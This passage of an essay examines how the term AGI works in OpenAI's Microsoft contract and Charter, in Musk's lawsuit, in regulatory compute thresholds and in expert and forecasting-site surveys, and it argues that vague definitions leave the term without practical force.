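| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft loses its claim to Astra, unless it wins a legal dispute |
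| 2023 | OpenAI's board, bound by a profit test | The 2019 test plus the ability to earn about $100 billion | Probably none before 2030 |
| October 2025 | An expert panel, after OpenAI's declaration | Unpublished | Payments and exclusivity end only if the panel agrees |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | None |

OpenAI could have changed Microsoft's rights by its own decision only under the 2019 terms. Microsoft would have had a good case against such a decision, because AI still does far less than half of the paid work that researchers have tested in full. If Microsoft had sued, a judge might have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means.

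Under the October 2025 terms, a great deal of money would have depended on the panel's decision. If OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue and took in $50 billion a year, verification of AGI at the end of 2026 would have saved OpenAI $40 billion over four years, compared with the fixed 2030 end date that replaced the panel's decision. With that much at stake, both companies would have fought over every appointment to the panel, and Brockman would have had to be much more careful about telling reporters that the AGI era had begun.

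Fixed dates and a cap are better contract terms than AGI because two accountants can apply them and get the same answer. But the companies also lost the panel, a rare case in which people would have had a duty to examine the evidence and rule on AGI, with a rich company on each side ready to challenge bad arguments. Now no payment depends on whether a declaration of AGI is right, so nobody has to find out. Three days after Astra's launch, Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived", and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's complaint that this was "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

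The April terms also no longer serve the clause's original purpose, which was to keep the most powerful technology out of an ordinary commercial licence. If OpenAI built a system in 2029 that could run most of the economy, Microsoft would get it on the same terms as a chatbot.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter contains a second commitment that depends on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI made this commitment because it was concerned that the last stage of development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It suggests that a typical trigger would be the other project having a better than even chance of success within two years.

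The trigger depends on a probability, but the Charter doesn't specify who estimates it. If OpenAI's staff gave Anthropic a 40% chance and Anthropic's own staff gave it 70%, it would be unclear whose figure counts. The estimate would also depend on what the estimators meant by AGI, and the promise binds OpenAI less if OpenAI uses the term loosely. It's doubtful that any lab is within two years of AGI by Hassabis's standard. OpenAI has probably reached AGI already by Brockman's, so no rival can get there first and the promise has lapsed.

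In August 2026 the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise to step aside intact, although several readers had thought in April that OpenAI had withdrawn it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, had set out five new principles, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, pointed out that stepping aside was no longer among them. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, because OpenAI can collaborate and still compete, and no stated condition triggers it.

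A rival almost certainly couldn't hold OpenAI to the Charter's commitment to assist a competitor. The Charter isn't a contract with Anthropic or anyone else, and it leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which OpenAI would have to sign. The state of California is in a better position. In its October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI undertook that its for-profit company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), would publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The attorney general could object if the Charter were removed from the website. It would be much harder to make OpenAI assist a competitor, because the relevant sentence is hedged with the words "typical" and "might".

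The one remaining body that could invoke the promise is OpenAI's own nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and its directors could do so whenever they liked. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, and the agreement with California requires the Foundation's directors to act in support of the mission. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so mostly the same people would be giving and receiving the order.

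Jakub Pachocki's proposal that labs agree on common limits addresses the same fear of a race, but it uses a measured level of capability instead of AGI. This makes it easier to apply, because a lab can calculate a model's perplexity but not how close it is to AGI. However, the proposal binds OpenAI only if its rivals agree, whereas the Charter committed OpenAI to act alone and to its own disadvantage.

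### AGI in court and in law

Musk came closest to making a court define AGI. In the first version of his suit, which he filed in February 2024 and withdrew that June, he asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. A complaint that HackerNoon reprinted alleges that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI" and then kept its technology closed for private gain. It cites Microsoft researchers' judgment that GPT-4 was an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, which does little to support the claim that GPT-4 had already reached it.

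In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans". This leaves out autonomy, economic value and the word "most". Read literally, it would cover a chess program. Such loose wording does little harm in the opening paragraph of a legal filing, but if the Microsoft contract had used it as the test for AGI, the condition for ending the licence would have been met before the licence began.

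The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. The issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and a charity can misuse donations whether or not it is close to its goal. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not think the court needed a definition of AGI, even though OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" as part of its legal purpose. The Information reports that she told jurors "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks.

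The court did not answer even that question. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it on May 18 and dismissed his claims.

The exhibits show how much OpenAI's founders had made depend on a term they hadn't defined. In August 2017 Musk's aide Shivon Zilis wrote that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had one non-negotiable demand of Musk, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. A month later the two wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that the company's current structure gave him a path to one. Altman told Musk in 2018 that he wouldn't take equity, but might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that wasn't AGI.

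Altman's condition required a definition of AGI, but Brockman and Sutskever's demand didn't, because a system powerful enough to make someone a dictator would be worth worrying about whether or not anyone called it AGI.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the term AGI when deciding which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models" and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26. A company can count operations during training without anyone having to judge how intelligent the model is. But the number of operations is only a rough guide to ability, so a lab that learns to train more efficiently can stay below the threshold with a more dangerous model.

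Astra's legal treatment at release didn't depend on Brockman's opinion of it. Constantin reports that the US government's pre-release review was voluntary, and that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. A lab that built AGI and used it only internally would therefore escape the European review. That is a strange result if the greatest danger comes from AI that speeds up a lab's own research.

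### How wording moves forecasts

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how the question describes it. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the years by which the combined answers gave each outcome a 50% chance, in this survey and in the group's 2022 survey.

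| Question | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 date for machines that could do every occupation is 69 years later than the date for machines that could do every task. It should be no later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. One possible reason for the gap is that the people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. It may be easier to imagine obstacles to replacing a surgeon than obstacles to automating "every task".

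The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than the news did. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the forecast date for tasks moved by 13 years, less than a fifth of the gap between the answers to the two questions. The researchers gave these answers before reasoning models existed, so the answers are no guide to what the same people would predict today. They are still a good reason to check which question the experts answered whenever someone quotes an expert forecast of AGI.

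Forecasting sites have a harder problem, because someone eventually has to rule on whether the event has happened. One such site, Metaculus, opened two questions on general AI in 2020 and used checklists instead of a definition. For the "weakly general" version, a single system had to pass a particular kind of Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. The stronger version required passing a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, scoring high on sets of exam and programming questions, and having the robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car from its instructions.

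Most people could agree on whether a robot had built the car, but a checklist can become outdated. The weaker question specified a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that has since ended. Developers also have little reason to train a leading model on a 1984 video game, so a system could be far more capable than the question's writers had in mind and still lack an official result on one item. Forecasters then have to predict whether anyone will run the test. Even an excellent forecast of when the question will close may therefore be a poor forecast of when machines will be able to do what people can.
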